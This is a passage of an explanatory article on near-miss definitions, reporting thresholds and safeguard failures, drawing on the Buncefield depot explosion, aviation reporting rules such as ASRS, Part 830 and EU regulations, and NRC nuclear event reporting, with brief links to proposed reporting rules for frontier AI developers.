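# Near-miss reporting, incident thresholds and the failures that safeguards can cause, in safety-critical industries and frontier AI

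## What is a near miss, and what does a reporting threshold do?

A near miss is an event that did little or no harm but could have done serious harm if one or a few things had gone differently. Examples include two airliners passing too close to each other and a nurse noticing the wrong drug in a syringe before injecting it. Airlines, nuclear operators and hospitals collect reports of near misses, sometimes because the law requires it, to try to fix weaknesses before they hurt anyone. They cannot report everything, so a reporting threshold sets which events someone must report, to whom and how soon. Much of what an industry knows about its dangers depends on where it sets this threshold.

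Many near misses cause no harm because a safeguard worked, though some are down to luck. A safeguard is any device, rule or check added to prevent or limit harm. Safeguards can also fail, activate unnecessarily and change the behaviour of the people they protect, and occasionally one has caused an accident. Regulators are now writing reporting rules for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies also use several layers of safeguards, so older industries' experience with reporting and safeguards is relevant to them.

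### A fuel tank with four safeguards

A hypothetical depot has one large petrol tank, which a pipeline fills at night. The petrol is the hazard, meaning the thing that can do harm. A level gauge shows the operator in the control room how full the tank is, and she closes the inlet valve when the level reaches the working limit. If the petrol rises a little above that limit, a separate sensor sets off a high-level alarm. If it rises further, an automatic shut-off closes the valve. A concrete containment wall surrounds the tank and is high enough to hold its entire contents.

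One night the gauge sticks at 80 percent while the level keeps rising. If the operator notices that the reading has not moved for an hour and closes the valve, the tank never passes its working limit. If she does not notice, the alarm sounds and she closes the valve. If the alarm fails, the shut-off closes the valve with a few centimetres to spare. If the shut-off fails too, petrol runs over the roof and collects behind the wall, and a crew pumps it out in the morning. If the wall leaks or a spark ignites the vapour, the depot has an accident, meaning an event that harms people, property or the environment.

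The stuck gauge is a precursor, an event or condition that forms part of a known path to an accident, whether or not an accident follows. The alarm and the shut-off together provide redundancy, which means that more than one component or person can do the same safety job, so it can still be done if one fails. The wall has a different job, which is to limit the damage after an overflow rather than prevent one.

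Definitions differ on which of these endings counts as a near miss. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), an American workshop report, gives a strict definition in which a near miss is an almost complete sequence that one further event would have turned into an accident. Only the overflow behind the wall meets that definition, because when the shut-off closes the valve, two more things would still have had to go wrong. The chemical industry uses a broader definition. The *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022), from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body, requires only that the event had a reasonable potential to escalate and that the escalation would have had serious consequences. The shut-off's closure is a near miss by that definition. The same guide ranks the overflow behind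 the wall above a near miss if it is large enough, because petrol has left the tank.

Nana, Schleeter and colleagues (2025), who studied near-miss reporting for the US Department of Defense, used an even looser definition: the potential for serious consequences and few, if any, actual ones. The term "precursor" is no more precise, since one chapter of the National Academy of Engineering volume defines it as an event that would have been consequential under slightly different conditions, which is roughly what other writers mean by a near miss. Anyone comparing near-miss counts between industries or companies therefore has to compare the definitions first.

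A real tank with nearly the same equipment overflowed at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, on 11 December 2005. *Buncefield*, by the COMAH (Control of Major Accident Hazards) Competent Authority, is the regulators' account of the causes. At 03:05 the gauge stopped registering the rise in level while petrol kept flowing in. The independent high-level switch, which should have shut the incoming pipelines, also failed, and from 05:37 petrol spilled out of vents in the roof. The vapour cloud spread to about 360 metres across and exploded just after 06:00. The explosion and fire injured over 40 people but killed nobody. The containment walls leaked, and fuel and firefighting foam reached the groundwater. Five companies were later convicted and had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to *Buncefield response*, a page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive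 (HSE).

### The four choices in a threshold

Whoever writes a reporting rule for the tank has to decide what triggers a report, who files it, when it is due, and whether it is compulsory or voluntary.

The trigger is the most important part of a reporting threshold. A rule can make an event reportable because it caused harm, could have caused harm, appears on a list, or activated a safeguard. The table applies each trigger to the same tank. The list used for the "Listed event" column has two entries: petrol outside the tank and a shut-off found out of order.

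| What happens | Actual harm | Potential harm | Listed event | Safeguard called on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge sticks; operator notices and closes the valve | no | arguable | no | no |
| Alarm sounds; operator closes the valve | no | arguable | no | yes |
| Shut-off closes the valve | no | yes | no | yes |
| Petrol overflows; the wall holds it | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Petrol gets past the wall and burns | yes | yes | yes | yes |
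| A test finds the shut-off seized, with no delivery under way | no | arguable | yes | no |
| Shut-off closes the valve on a half-full tank | no | arguable | no | no |

A harm trigger is the easiest to apply and the hardest to evade, but in the tank example it produces only one report, after the fire. The upper tiers of the CCPS scheme are partly based on harm. The top tier includes injuries that keep a worker off the job, and fires or explosions that cost the company at least $100,000 directly. For the second tier, the direct-cost threshold is $2,500. A spill can also qualify without causing harm, based on the quantity of material released within an hour, even if a wall or other secondary containment holds all of it.

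A reporting threshold based on potential harm captures far more events than one based on actual harm, but it leaves more room for dispute. Someone has to judge what would have happened next, and two honest people can class the same alarm differently. The operator who has just silenced the alarm also has reasons to assume the outcome would have been mild.

A list of reportable events prevents arguments over what to report, but it includes only what its author thought of. The list above omits the night when the shut-off saved the tank, because its author was thinking of spills and broken equipment. Nothing spilled that night, and the shut-off worked as it should.

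The fourth trigger, a call on a safeguard, covers that night's event without anyone having to speculate. CCPS counts such a call as a near miss whether the safety system works or fails. But this trigger also misses some problems, such as the shut-off that seized in March, because no overfill has called on it yet. The guide therefore also counts failed inspections, failed tests and bypassed safety systems as near misses. The last row of the table shows another gap, spurious actuation, which is when a safeguard acts though it wasn't needed. For mechanical shutdown systems, the guide counts calls that come from a valid signal, so a shut-off that trips on a faulty sensor might not be counted, even though a valve that slams shut mid-delivery can send a pressure surge back up the pipeline.

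Counting demands on safeguards also requires a definition of a safeguard. The COMAH Competent Authority found that supervisors at Buncefield relied on the high-level alarms to control filling, and sometimes let the level rise past them when storage was short. A rule that counted every alarm there as a demand would have included a lot of ordinary work. Aviation, nuclear power and healthcare each use a different mix of reporting triggers.

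The people around the tank can report different things. The operator sees the gauge stick, and a maintenance contractor finds the seized shut-off. Only the company, or a regulator with reports from several companies, can notice that the same model of shut-off has seized at four depots. At Buncefield, supervisors called in the contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, some of the times the gauge stuck, but Motherwell's staff never asked why the calls kept coming.

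A shorter deadline warns others sooner but leaves less time to understand what happened. Operators of other depots with the same shut-off would want to know that night that it had seized, but finding the reason may take a month. A rule can require a short notice first and a full account later, though the reporter then has to write two reports.

Mandatory reporting gives a regulator some hope of a complete record. Voluntary reporting captures events that no rule foresaw, but the number of reports depends on people's willingness to write them. CCPS warns that reports tend to rise when a company first starts a near-miss programme, and treats the rise as a good sign because staff have begun to notice near misses. The two systems can be combined. For AI, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from the people who use their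 models. Under either system, companies have a reason to keep quiet. As the National Academy of Engineering committee observed, a written report of a precursor can become evidence, after an accident, that the company knew of the problem and did nothing, so some organisations may prefer to pass the information on by word of mouth.

However the four choices are made, the threshold can be too high or too low. A threshold that is too high, or defined too exactly, misses serious events that nobody anticipated. If it is too low, false alarms bury the serious events and staff come to think the system is worthless. The same committee advised that even a strict scheme should leave a way to report something severe and unforeseen. It added that a precise definition may be impossible for a technology that is new or has not yet had a quantitative risk analysis. The tank is an easy case because engineers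 know the ways a tank can overflow.

### Slices of cheese

The usual picture of a tank like this one comes from the British psychologist James Reason. *Human error* (Reason, 2000), written for doctors, describes each defence as a slice of Swiss cheese, mostly solid but with holes that open, close and move. An accident happens when holes in every slice line up for a moment and the hazard passes through. Some holes are active failures, the slips of people at the controls, while others are latent, such as a maintenance budget cut years earlier. *Understanding the “Swiss Cheese Model” and Its Application to Patient Safety* (Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues, 2022) explains that Reason's theory places the failed barriers at four levels, from the unsafe act itself up to the organisation's decisions.

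The model explains why a stuck gauge on its own rarely hurts anybody, and it directs an investigator's attention from the operator to the people who bought and maintained the equipment. Its main limit is that it draws the slices as separate objects. If an alarm and a shut-off each fail once in every hundred times they are needed, and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in ten thousand. Backups are attractive because the probabilities multiply in this way, but they do so only if the failures are independent. At Buncefield, failures of the gauge and the alarms were not. The tank had three high-level alarms below the independent switch, and all three relied on the gauge's reading. When the gauge froze below their set points, none of them could sound, so one fault had gone through four slices. Slices can also fail together for subtler reasons, such as a shared contractor.

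*Hot cheese*, a paper that offers a revised version with more realistic layers, reports a related objection, that Reason's picture is too simple and too static for a complex system. CCPS concedes that the picture is oversimplified but uses it anyway. Larouzee (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, defends the model and concludes that it remains relevant. Both sides can be right, because they have different uses in mind. The picture is a useful reminder to look behind the last person who touched the valve, but using it to calculate how safe the tank is encourages people to multiply the layers' failure probabilities, a method that Buncefield showed to be unreliable.

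Reports of precursors can be used to check that multiplication. The National Academy of Engineering committee reasoned that if the gauge and the alarm share a weakness, both will fail together more often than their separate failure rates predict. A depot that records these failures can find this out before any petrol spills.

### How a working backup hides a failure

A made-up example shows why those records tend to be missing. Suppose the pipeline fills the tank 200 times a year, and the gauge, the alarm and the shut-off each fail independently once in a hundred times. For simplicity, assume the operator never spots a stuck gauge herself. On average, the gauge then sticks twice a year, and the alarm usually catches it. The shut-off has to act once in 50 years, and the tank overflows once in 5,000 years.

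If the gauge deteriorates until it sticks on one filling in ten, calls on the alarm rise from two a year to twenty, and the expected overflow rate rises from once in 5,000 years to once in 500. Nobody at the depot will notice the change by counting spills, because there were none last year and there will almost certainly be none this year. If the alarm then fails too, the shut-off has to act twenty times a year and the tank will overflow about once in five years, though a manager who checked the record would still find it clean on most days. A reporting rule triggered by calls on a safeguard would have produced a warning within months, while a rule triggered by harm would have produced none until the tank overflowed.

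The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described the same effect in general terms. According to the notes in *Rasmussen's model of operational boundaries*, breaching one of several overlapping defences has no immediate, visible effect, so the defences tend to decay over time wherever there is steady pressure to cut costs. Cook, a writer on patient safety, goes further in *How Complex Systems Fail*, arguing that complex systems always run partly broken, kept going by redundancy and by people who work around the faults. Cook doubts that anyone could identify the fatal combination of small faults before an accident, because the mixture keeps changing. This is a fair warning against hindsight, but it is a stronger objection to predicting a particular accident than to counting how often the shut-off has had to act.

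Buncefield's gauge stuck 14 times between 31 August and the night of the explosion. Supervisors often fixed it by raising the gauge to the top of its travel and letting it settle again. The COMAH Competent Authority found that the site's electronic defects log recorded none of this and that the operations manager did not know how often the gauge was failing. The high-level switch was also frequently out of action. Each device's failures made the depot more dependent on the other, and no manager looked at the two problems together.

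The switch also shows that every safeguard adds something that can fail. It had a lever so that staff could test it, and after a test a padlock had to hold the lever in the working position. The installers thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering and left it off. Without it, the lever could stay in or drop to a position that disabled the switch, and that is what happened. Some 24 minutes after the tank began to overflow, someone on site pressed the fire alarm, which started the firewater pump. A spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud, though a cloud that size might well have ignited anyway.

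One supervisor had noticed that the gauge was becoming unreliable and had asked for a backup high-level switch. If the depot had bought a second switch from the same supplier, and the same contractor had fitted it without a padlock, it could easily have failed in the same way as the first.

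## How does aviation decide what must be reported?

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Dulles Airport, outside Washington. It had just reached 7,000 feet when a controller cleared it for the approach to runway 12, according to *Boeing 727-231*, an account of the crash by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control. The crew took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet, but that minimum applied only nearer the airport. The aircraft hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

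Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance on the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. The pilots realised how close they had come only after landing. They told United, which warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots elsewhere, according to *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. United had also told the FAA that the wording of approach clearances confused its crews. AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, quotes Linda Connell, who later directed the NASA system, as saying that the FAA "didn't know what to do with the information".

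The FAA set up its own reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in six months. Pilots had reason to stay away, since the FAA can suspend their licences. The FAA then turned to NASA, which has no power over pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the FAA pays for and NASA runs, opened on 15 April 1976. It takes voluntary, confidential reports in addition to those required by law.

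### What the law requires

Countries base their rules on *Annex 13* of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states. The annex defines an accident as an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, the aircraft sustains damage that would normally need major repair, or the aircraft goes missing. In 1994 ICAO added requirements to notify and investigate serious incidents. ICAO's *Identification of serious incidents* reproduces the definition of a serious incident as one whose circumstances indicate "a high probability of an accident".

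An attachment to the annex gives examples, as guidance only. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) has a similar list, which includes a near collision that requires an avoidance manoeuvre and "controlled flight into terrain only marginally avoided". Controlled flight into terrain means a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground, as TWA 514's crew did and United's nearly did.

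A "high probability" of an accident is hard to judge when the flight landed safely. An Australian paper for ICAO says that some of the listed examples do not always meet the definition, and reports a suspicion that countries investigate too few serious incidents. In 2020 ICAO added risk-based guidance. The version on the website of Hong Kong's Transport and Logistics Bureau has two tests: whether an accident was the most credible way for the event to develop, and whether the remaining defences were effective or limited. An event is classed as a serious incident only when an accident was credible and the defences were limited. If one engine of a twin-engine airliner fails in the cruise, an accident is credible, but the other engine and a trained crew remain, so the event would usually be an ordinary incident, unlike the United event, in which only luck remained to prevent an accident.

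American law lists the kinds of incident that aircraft operators must report. The list is in *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*, a part of the Code of Federal Regulations usually known as Part 830. It defines an incident broadly, as anything short of an accident that "affects or could affect the safety of operations", but doesn't require operators to report most incidents. They must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent body that investigates accidents, of any accident and of twelve kinds of serious incident. Some of the twelve involve harm, such as more than $25,000 of damage to property other than the aircraft. Others are breakdowns, such as a fire in flight. Several are cases in which a safeguard had to be used, such as when a large aircraft has to rely on its last hydraulic system to move its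 control surfaces, or when a large aircraft is evacuated through its emergency exits.

The entry on collision avoidance shows how much the wording matters. Airliners carry equipment that tracks nearby aircraft and, if one comes too close, issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. In a January 2010 rule, the NTSB (2010) added some of these advisories to the list, along with the loss of cockpit displays and some runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway where it should not be. The entry at first included advisories in Class A airspace, the high-altitude band where airliners cruise. In 2015, after reviewing operators' reports, the NTSB decided it could manage with fewer. An operator now has to report an advisory only if the aircraft was on an instrument flight plan and obeying the instruction was necessary to avert "a substantial risk of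 collision", which someone at the airline has to judge before reporting it.

None of the twelve entries covers an aircraft that nearly hits the ground, so Part 830 would not require anyone to report a repeat of the 1974 United flight.

It would be reportable in Europe. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), from the European Parliament and Council, requires people in aviation to report events that may pose a significant risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1018* (2015) lists those events in several annexes. The table compares some entries with the American list.

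| Event | On the US list? | On the EU lists? |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft nearly hits the ground | no | yes |
| Resolution advisory without a substantial risk of collision | no | yes |
| Crew abandons a take-off | no | yes |
| Automatic protection steps in to prevent a stall | no | yes |
| Large aircraft down to its last hydraulic system for the flight controls | yes | yes, as a loss of redundancy |
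| Safety-critical system malfunctions in a maintenance test | no | yes, if the malfunction is significant |
| Crew fatigue that could affect safe flying | no | yes |

The European lists therefore cover safeguards that worked and backups found broken before anyone needed them. They also include bird strikes, unruly passengers and many abandoned take-offs that were never close to an accident. The American list requires less paperwork from operators, but it leaves most near misses to voluntary reports.

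The two systems also differ in who must report. Part 830 binds the operator, while the EU regulation binds individuals, including captains, maintenance engineers, air traffic controllers and the ground staff who fuel and load aircraft. They must report an event within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, normally to their employer, which then has up to 72 hours to tell the authority. If the employer's analysis finds an actual or potential risk, it must send preliminary results within 30 days of the first report and, in principle, final ones within three months. Under Part 830, the operator must notify the NTSB immediately and, after an accident, file a written report within ten days. After a serious incident, it must file a written report only if the NTSB requests one.

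These thresholds have barely changed in recent years. The American list was the same in October 2026 as in December 2015. New provisions in Annex 13 will apply to investigations involving unmanned aircraft from 26 November 2026. ICAO adopted a further amendment on 27 March 2026, after governments halted some accident investigations or handed them to other organisations. The amendment, which applies from 23 November 2028, gives guidance on conflicts of interest and makes clear that investigators must have unrestricted access to evidence. It deals with how countries investigate and does not change which events count.

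### Scoring how close it came

Europe's lists of reportable events are so long that authorities need a way to find the few alarming reports among the many routine ones. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) provides a scheme for scoring events by the harm they could have caused, whatever the actual outcome. The analyst first identifies the worst likely accident the event could have become and gives it a letter grade based on how many people might have died. An airborne collision involving an airliner with more than 100 passengers gets an X, the top grade.

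The analyst then rates how much still stood between the event and the accident, on a scale from 0 to 9. The scheme has eight barriers in a fixed order, each with a weight. The first seven are equipment design (5), planning before the flight (2), procedures (3), human awareness (2), warning systems (3), last-moment recovery (1) and "protections" (1), which includes sheer luck. The eighth replaces "protections" for low-energy events such as damage on the ground. The analyst adds the weight of the barrier that stopped the event to the weights of any later barriers that had not failed, then converts the total to the final rating. Earlier barriers do not count, because the event had already got past them.

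Suppose that two full airliners are converging because of a controller's mistake. The score depends on what keeps them apart:

| What prevents the collision | Weights counted | Score | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller notices in time | 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7 | X4 | yellow |
| The crews obey a resolution advisory in clear air | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 | X3 | yellow |
| The crews obey it in cloud, where they could not have seen each other | 3 + 1 = 4 | X2 | red |
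| The equipment stays silent and a pilot swerves | 1 + 1 = 2 | X1 | red |
| Luck alone | 1 | X1 | red |

Red marks the highest risk. Each score also has a numerical value, so that many events can be added up. The value rises tenfold with each step from X4, worth 100, to X1, worth 100,000. The cloud in the third row removes only one point of weight, but it turns the event from yellow to red and multiplies its value by ten. The regulation does not explain where the weights or the factor of ten come from. The scheme is a reasonable way to decide which report to read first, but a yearly total of the values depends heavily on small judgements about a few bad events.

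The scheme does at least cover the kind of event that preceded TWA 514. The United flight landed with nobody hurt and nothing damaged, but it would have scored red for any size of airliner because only luck kept it from hitting the mountain.

### What happens to a voluntary report

Anyone can file a report with ASRS, whether or not they broke a rule. A pilot who descended below an assigned altitude, for example, describes the flight on a form with a detachable strip for her name and contact details. A safety analyst screens the report and may contact her with questions. NASA then date-stamps the strip, returns it to her, and removes anything else in the report that could identify her. NASA keeps no record of her name, so the stamped strip is her only proof that she filed.

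If a report suggests a hazard that needs fixing, NASA alerts an organisation with the authority to act, such as an airport or the FAA, but it cannot order the recipient to do anything. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million reports and sent over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. These figures don't show whether reporting has reduced accidents, a question that the 2025 mid-air collision over Washington made more pressing. NASA also publishes many reports, with names removed, in a public database and a monthly newsletter, so pilots can read about problems that pilots at other airlines ran into.

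NASA says its Aviation Safety Reporting System generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846. Airline and air-taxi pilots wrote 4,695 of those, private and other general-aviation pilots 1,418, flight attendants 1,302, air traffic controllers 266 and mechanics 260. These figures don't measure how often events happen, partly because people have a particular incentive to report when they may have broken a rule.

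That incentive is a waiver of the penalty. The conditions are in an FAA policy document, Advisory Circular 00-46F. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, and the finding stays on her record, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime and no accident, and did not reveal that she lacks the competence or qualifications to fly;
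- the FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years;
- she can prove that she sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the time when she became aware of it or should have.

A separate regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, bars the FAA from using the reports themselves as evidence against anyone. The scheme's protections do not cover accidents or crimes. NASA passes accident reports sent to ASRS to the NTSB and the FAA with the reporter's name still on them, and it refers reports of crimes to the Department of Justice.

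### Airline programmes and flight data

Removing names protects reporters, but it also prevents anyone from asking them follow-up questions months later. Many American airlines run Aviation Safety Action Programs, in which employees report to the airline under their own names. A committee of representatives from the airline, the FAA and usually the employee's union jointly decides whether to accept each report and how to respond. The response may be retraining for the employee or a changed procedure for everyone. The committee rejects reports that involve crime, drugs, alcohol, deliberate falsification or intentional disregard for safety.

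All of these schemes depend on someone noticing an event and reporting it. The United crew did not know during the approach that anything was wrong, and a tired crew that lands too fast may prefer not to report it. Flight-data monitoring can find such events without a report. Aircraft record data such as speed, height and control settings on every flight. After landing, software compares the recording with preset limits and flags events such as a steep descent close to the ground or flaps extended late. International standards and EU law require such a programme for airlines' aeroplanes above 27 tonnes, while in the United States it is voluntary.

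Pilots accepted this surveillance on conditions. The FAA has promised not to use data from approved programmes for enforcement, except in cases of criminal or deliberate acts. At many airlines, only one trusted person, often a pilot from the union, can identify the crew of a flagged flight.

The software finds only what someone has programmed it to look for, and the data don't show why a crew acted as it did. A recording of the United approach would have shown a descent to 1,800 feet far from the runway. Only the pilots could report that they had misunderstood a phrase on the radio, which was what other airlines needed to know.

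### Keeping reports away from the enforcer

The failure of the FAA's 1975 programme is the clearest argument for giving confidential reports to a body that cannot punish. The TWA crash provides a second argument. According to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System's summary of the NTSB's findings, the crew descended because the approach chart showed the altitude limits poorly and air traffic terminology was confusing. The controllers worked for the FAA, so an FAA office collecting reports about that approach would have been collecting evidence against its own organisation. United's experience suggests that such evidence received little attention.

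Investigators are separate from the regulator for a similar reason. The NTSB can criticise the FAA and recommend changes to it, but cannot fine an airline. Annex 13 requires countries to have an independent investigation authority and to keep its work separate from proceedings about blame. A witness who expects her statement to be used in a prosecution has good reason to say as little as possible.

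A European Parliament and Council regulation requires the same separation. Every organisation must appoint people to handle reports independently, national databases must contain no names, and nobody may use the reports to attribute blame or liability. The regulation also defines just culture, the policy of not punishing people for honest errors they report. Front-line staff must not be punished for actions "commensurate with their experience and training", but this protection does not cover gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

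Three protections follow from that definition. Subject to national criminal law, authorities must not bring proceedings over unintended breaches that they learn of only through a report. They may not use a report against its author, or anyone named in it, in disciplinary or administrative proceedings. Employers may not penalise staff because of what a report contains, and each country must designate a body to which employees can complain if they are penalised in this way.

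The usual objection is that such promises protect careless people. A pilot who knows that filing a report will protect her licence may be less careful with the next checklist, and passengers can fairly expect bad pilots to be grounded. The exclusions partly answer this objection. Neither system protects deliberate violations. The EU protections also lapse when someone shows a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" and a profound failure of professional responsibility, and either causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. In the United States, someone who habitually ignores checklists is unlikely to remain eligible for long, because a single finding of a violation rules out another waiver for five years.

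Ordinary carelessness is the difficult case, because it's usually inadvertent. The European rule is easier to defend here. When an authority learns of a breach only from a report, it gives up a case it would never have had otherwise. The American waiver also covers violations that the FAA discovered itself, for example on radar. A pilot caught that way avoids a suspension if she filed her report in time. The FAA accepts this because pilots seldom know whether anyone noticed a mistake, so the waiver gives them a reason to report every one.

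The protection is also weaker than "immunity" implies. EU law lets injured people sue and leaves criminal prosecution to each country, so the same honest report may lead to prosecution in one member state but not in another. The regulation requires safety authorities and courts to agree in advance how to balance justice against the need for people to keep reporting, but it doesn't specify what that balance should be.

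## How does nuclear power decide what must be reported?

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. Pumps have to keep water moving past the fuel, and most of them need electricity. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel overheats and melts, which engineers call core damage. Plants therefore have several ways to stop the reactor, several ways to cool it, and diesel generators in case the grid fails. A thick containment building surrounds the reactor to hold in any radioactive material that escapes, just as the wall around the petrol tank is there to hold in spilled fuel.

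Core damage is so rare that a rule based on harm would produce almost no reports. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, therefore mostly requires plants to report on the condition of their safeguards. Its analysts then estimate how close the more serious events came to core damage by calculating a probability from a model of the plant. Europe's aviation authorities do something similar with a table of fixed weights.

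### Calls within hours

According to an NRC training text, event reports are meant to help with the emergency response and to feed operating experience back to the plants. Roughly speaking, each purpose has its own rule.

The rule for emergencies is section 50.72 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.72), published online as eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*. A plant that declares an emergency must tell state or local agencies, then immediately notify the NRC, no later than an hour after the declaration. The rule also lists eleven events short of an emergency. In the table, "operating limits" means the plant's Technical Specifications, the part of its licence that sets out which equipment must be working and what to do when it isn't. The last column shows a change NRC staff proposed in 2024.

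| Event | Deadline | 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Staff deliberately depart from the operating limits, as the rules allow in an emergency | 1 hour | keep |
| Plant begins a shutdown that its operating limits require | 4 hours | keep |
| Emergency cooling water enters the reactor's cooling system, or should have | 4 hours | delete |
| The reactor's shutdown system acts while the reactor is running | 4 hours | keep |
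| Event leads to a news release or a report to another government agency | 4 hours | delete |
| The plant or one of its main safety barriers is seriously degraded | 8 hours | keep |
| The plant is in a condition nobody has analysed, and significantly less safe | 8 hours | keep |
| Another listed safety system acts on a valid signal | 8 hours | delete |
| A fault could have prevented a safety function, such as removing heat | 8 hours | delete |
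| A contaminated person goes to an outside medical facility | 8 hours | delete |
| The plant loses much of its ability to assess an emergency, respond off site or communicate | 8 hours | delete |

Only the entry for a contaminated person necessarily involves harm to someone, though the news-release entry can cover a death at the plant. Most of the other entries describe a safeguard that operated, could not have operated or had weakened.

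A "valid" signal comes from real conditions in the plant or from an operator who meant to start the system, so a plant doesn't have to call the NRC when a faulty sensor starts a diesel generator. It does have to call about a reactor shutdown, whether or not the signal was valid, unless the shutdown was part of a planned sequence. The NRC explains how to apply the triggers in its guidance document NUREG-1022 (third revision, January 2013).

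The first call often lacks detail, so operators must keep calling the regulator as the event develops. They must immediately report anything that gets worse, how well their response is working, and "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". The last requirement is unusual because it makes operators report gaps in their own understanding.

### A written report within 60 days

The second rule, 10 CFR 50.73, requires a written licensee event report within 60 days of discovery. Its text, in eCFR's *Licensee event report system*, repeats many of the triggers for a call and adds others. For example, a plant must report that it operated outside its permitted limits, or that a fire actually threatened its safety. One of the triggers is a release that raises the concentration of radioactive material in the air outside the plant's restricted area to more than 20 times the permitted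 level, averaged over an hour.

The written rule also requires a plant to report a spurious actuation, in which a safety system acts on a false signal, unless the system was properly out of service or had already done its job. For most false signals, a phone call within the 60 days is enough.

Other entries cover backups that share a weakness. A safety system usually has two or more trains, each a set of pumps, valves and power supplies that can do the job alone. If one train fails and another in the same system could have done the job, the plant need not report a lost safety function. But it must report a single cause that disables two independent trains in one system, or at least one train in each of several systems. If the petrol depot had two shut-offs and a test found one seized, these entries would not require a report. The depot would have to report a missing padlock that disabled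 both, even if no petrol was moving at the time.

One entry covers a single cause that could have disabled trains in different systems, but it exempts a shared dependency that is a natural or expected consequence of the approved design. The exemption keeps plants from reporting the same known feature repeatedly. It also means that nobody reports under that entry when the approved design is itself the mistake, as it arguably was at Buncefield, where three alarms relied on one gauge.

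The report has to be clear to someone who knows nuclear plants but not this one. It must give the cause of each failure, if known, and the manufacturer and model number of each failed component, so the NRC can spot faults that plants share. It must also state which other equipment could have done the failed equipment's job, so an analyst can work out how much protection was left.

### The push for fewer calls

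The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) amended these rules to reduce reports of events with little or no safety significance. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked the NRC to stop requiring any of the non-emergency calls.

The staff recommended a smaller cut. *Proposed Rule* (Furstenau, 2024), a paper from the agency's acting executive director, proposed deleting the six entries marked in the table, on the grounds that those events were not important to safety, did not need prompt action by the NRC or would come to its attention in other ways. Written reports would still be required. The estimated net benefit to the NRC and the industry was $3.7 million to $4.7 million over the life of the rule, depending on the discount rate, which is not much for a fleet of more than 90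 reactors.

Two members of the public had suggested keeping only the calls that have no matching written report, according to a later NRC notice. The staff's plan does nearly the reverse. All five entries it keeps have a written counterpart, while three of the six it deletes do not: the news release, the contaminated person and the loss of emergency capability. The staff were judging urgency rather than duplication, which makes sense for an emergency line, but the plan leaves inspectors as the main source of information on those three.

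One NRC employee formally objected that the plan would reduce openness and shift work onto resident inspectors (the NRC staff stationed at each plant), which the commissioners had forbidden in 2021. An alternative proposal from within the staff would have kept the calls about safety systems and lost safety functions, but possibly given plants more than eight hours to make them. That looks like the better compromise. Furstenau acknowledges that the public would learn of some events later under the staff's plan. The NRC normally posts these calls on its website by the next business day, while a written report can take two months.

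None of this had taken effect by July 2026, when the eCFR text still had all eleven entries. The NRC last amended the rule on calls in March 2023 and the rule on written reports in 2007. Its staff had planned to send the commissioners a final rule in February 2026, according to Sieracki's NRC slides, *50.72 Proposed Rule*. Instead, in September 2026, the NRC proposed a much broader overhaul of reactor regulation. Among other changes, it would update non-emergency event reporting and reduce routine reporting and record-keeping, according to gHale (2026), *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*. The public has 30 days from publication in the Federal Register to comment, and the existing rules apply until the NRC adopts a final version.

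Any lost calls could matter more if the NRC also cuts inspections. In February 2026 NRC staff recommended changes that could reduce the hours spent on direct inspections by 38 percent, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). The 2024 paper's case for fewer calls depended on normal inspections to keep the NRC informed. Either cut might be reasonable on its own, but that case needs redoing if there will also be less inspection.

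### The warning before Three Mile Island

A plant can report an event promptly without changing what happens at other plants. On 24 September 1977, Davis-Besse, a new plant in Ohio, was running at about 9 percent power when a fault interrupted its feedwater, the water that carries heat away from the reactor's cooling system. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let steam out, as it should have, but then stuck open.

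Cooling water escaped through the valve, and emergency pumps started automatically to replace it. Steam forming elsewhere in the cooling system pushed water into the pressuriser, a tank that controls the system's pressure. The operators saw the water level in the tank rising, concluded that the reactor had too much water, and stopped the pumps. It took them about 20 minutes to realise that the relief valve was open and to close another valve in the same line. The fuel was producing little heat, so nothing melted.

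The NRC and Babcock & Wilcox, which designed the reactor, both investigated. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer, warned colleagues that the same mistake at a higher power could have uncovered the fuel. He wanted the company to tell its customers when it was safe to stop the pumps. His advice was delayed between departments, and customers still had not received it more than a year later.

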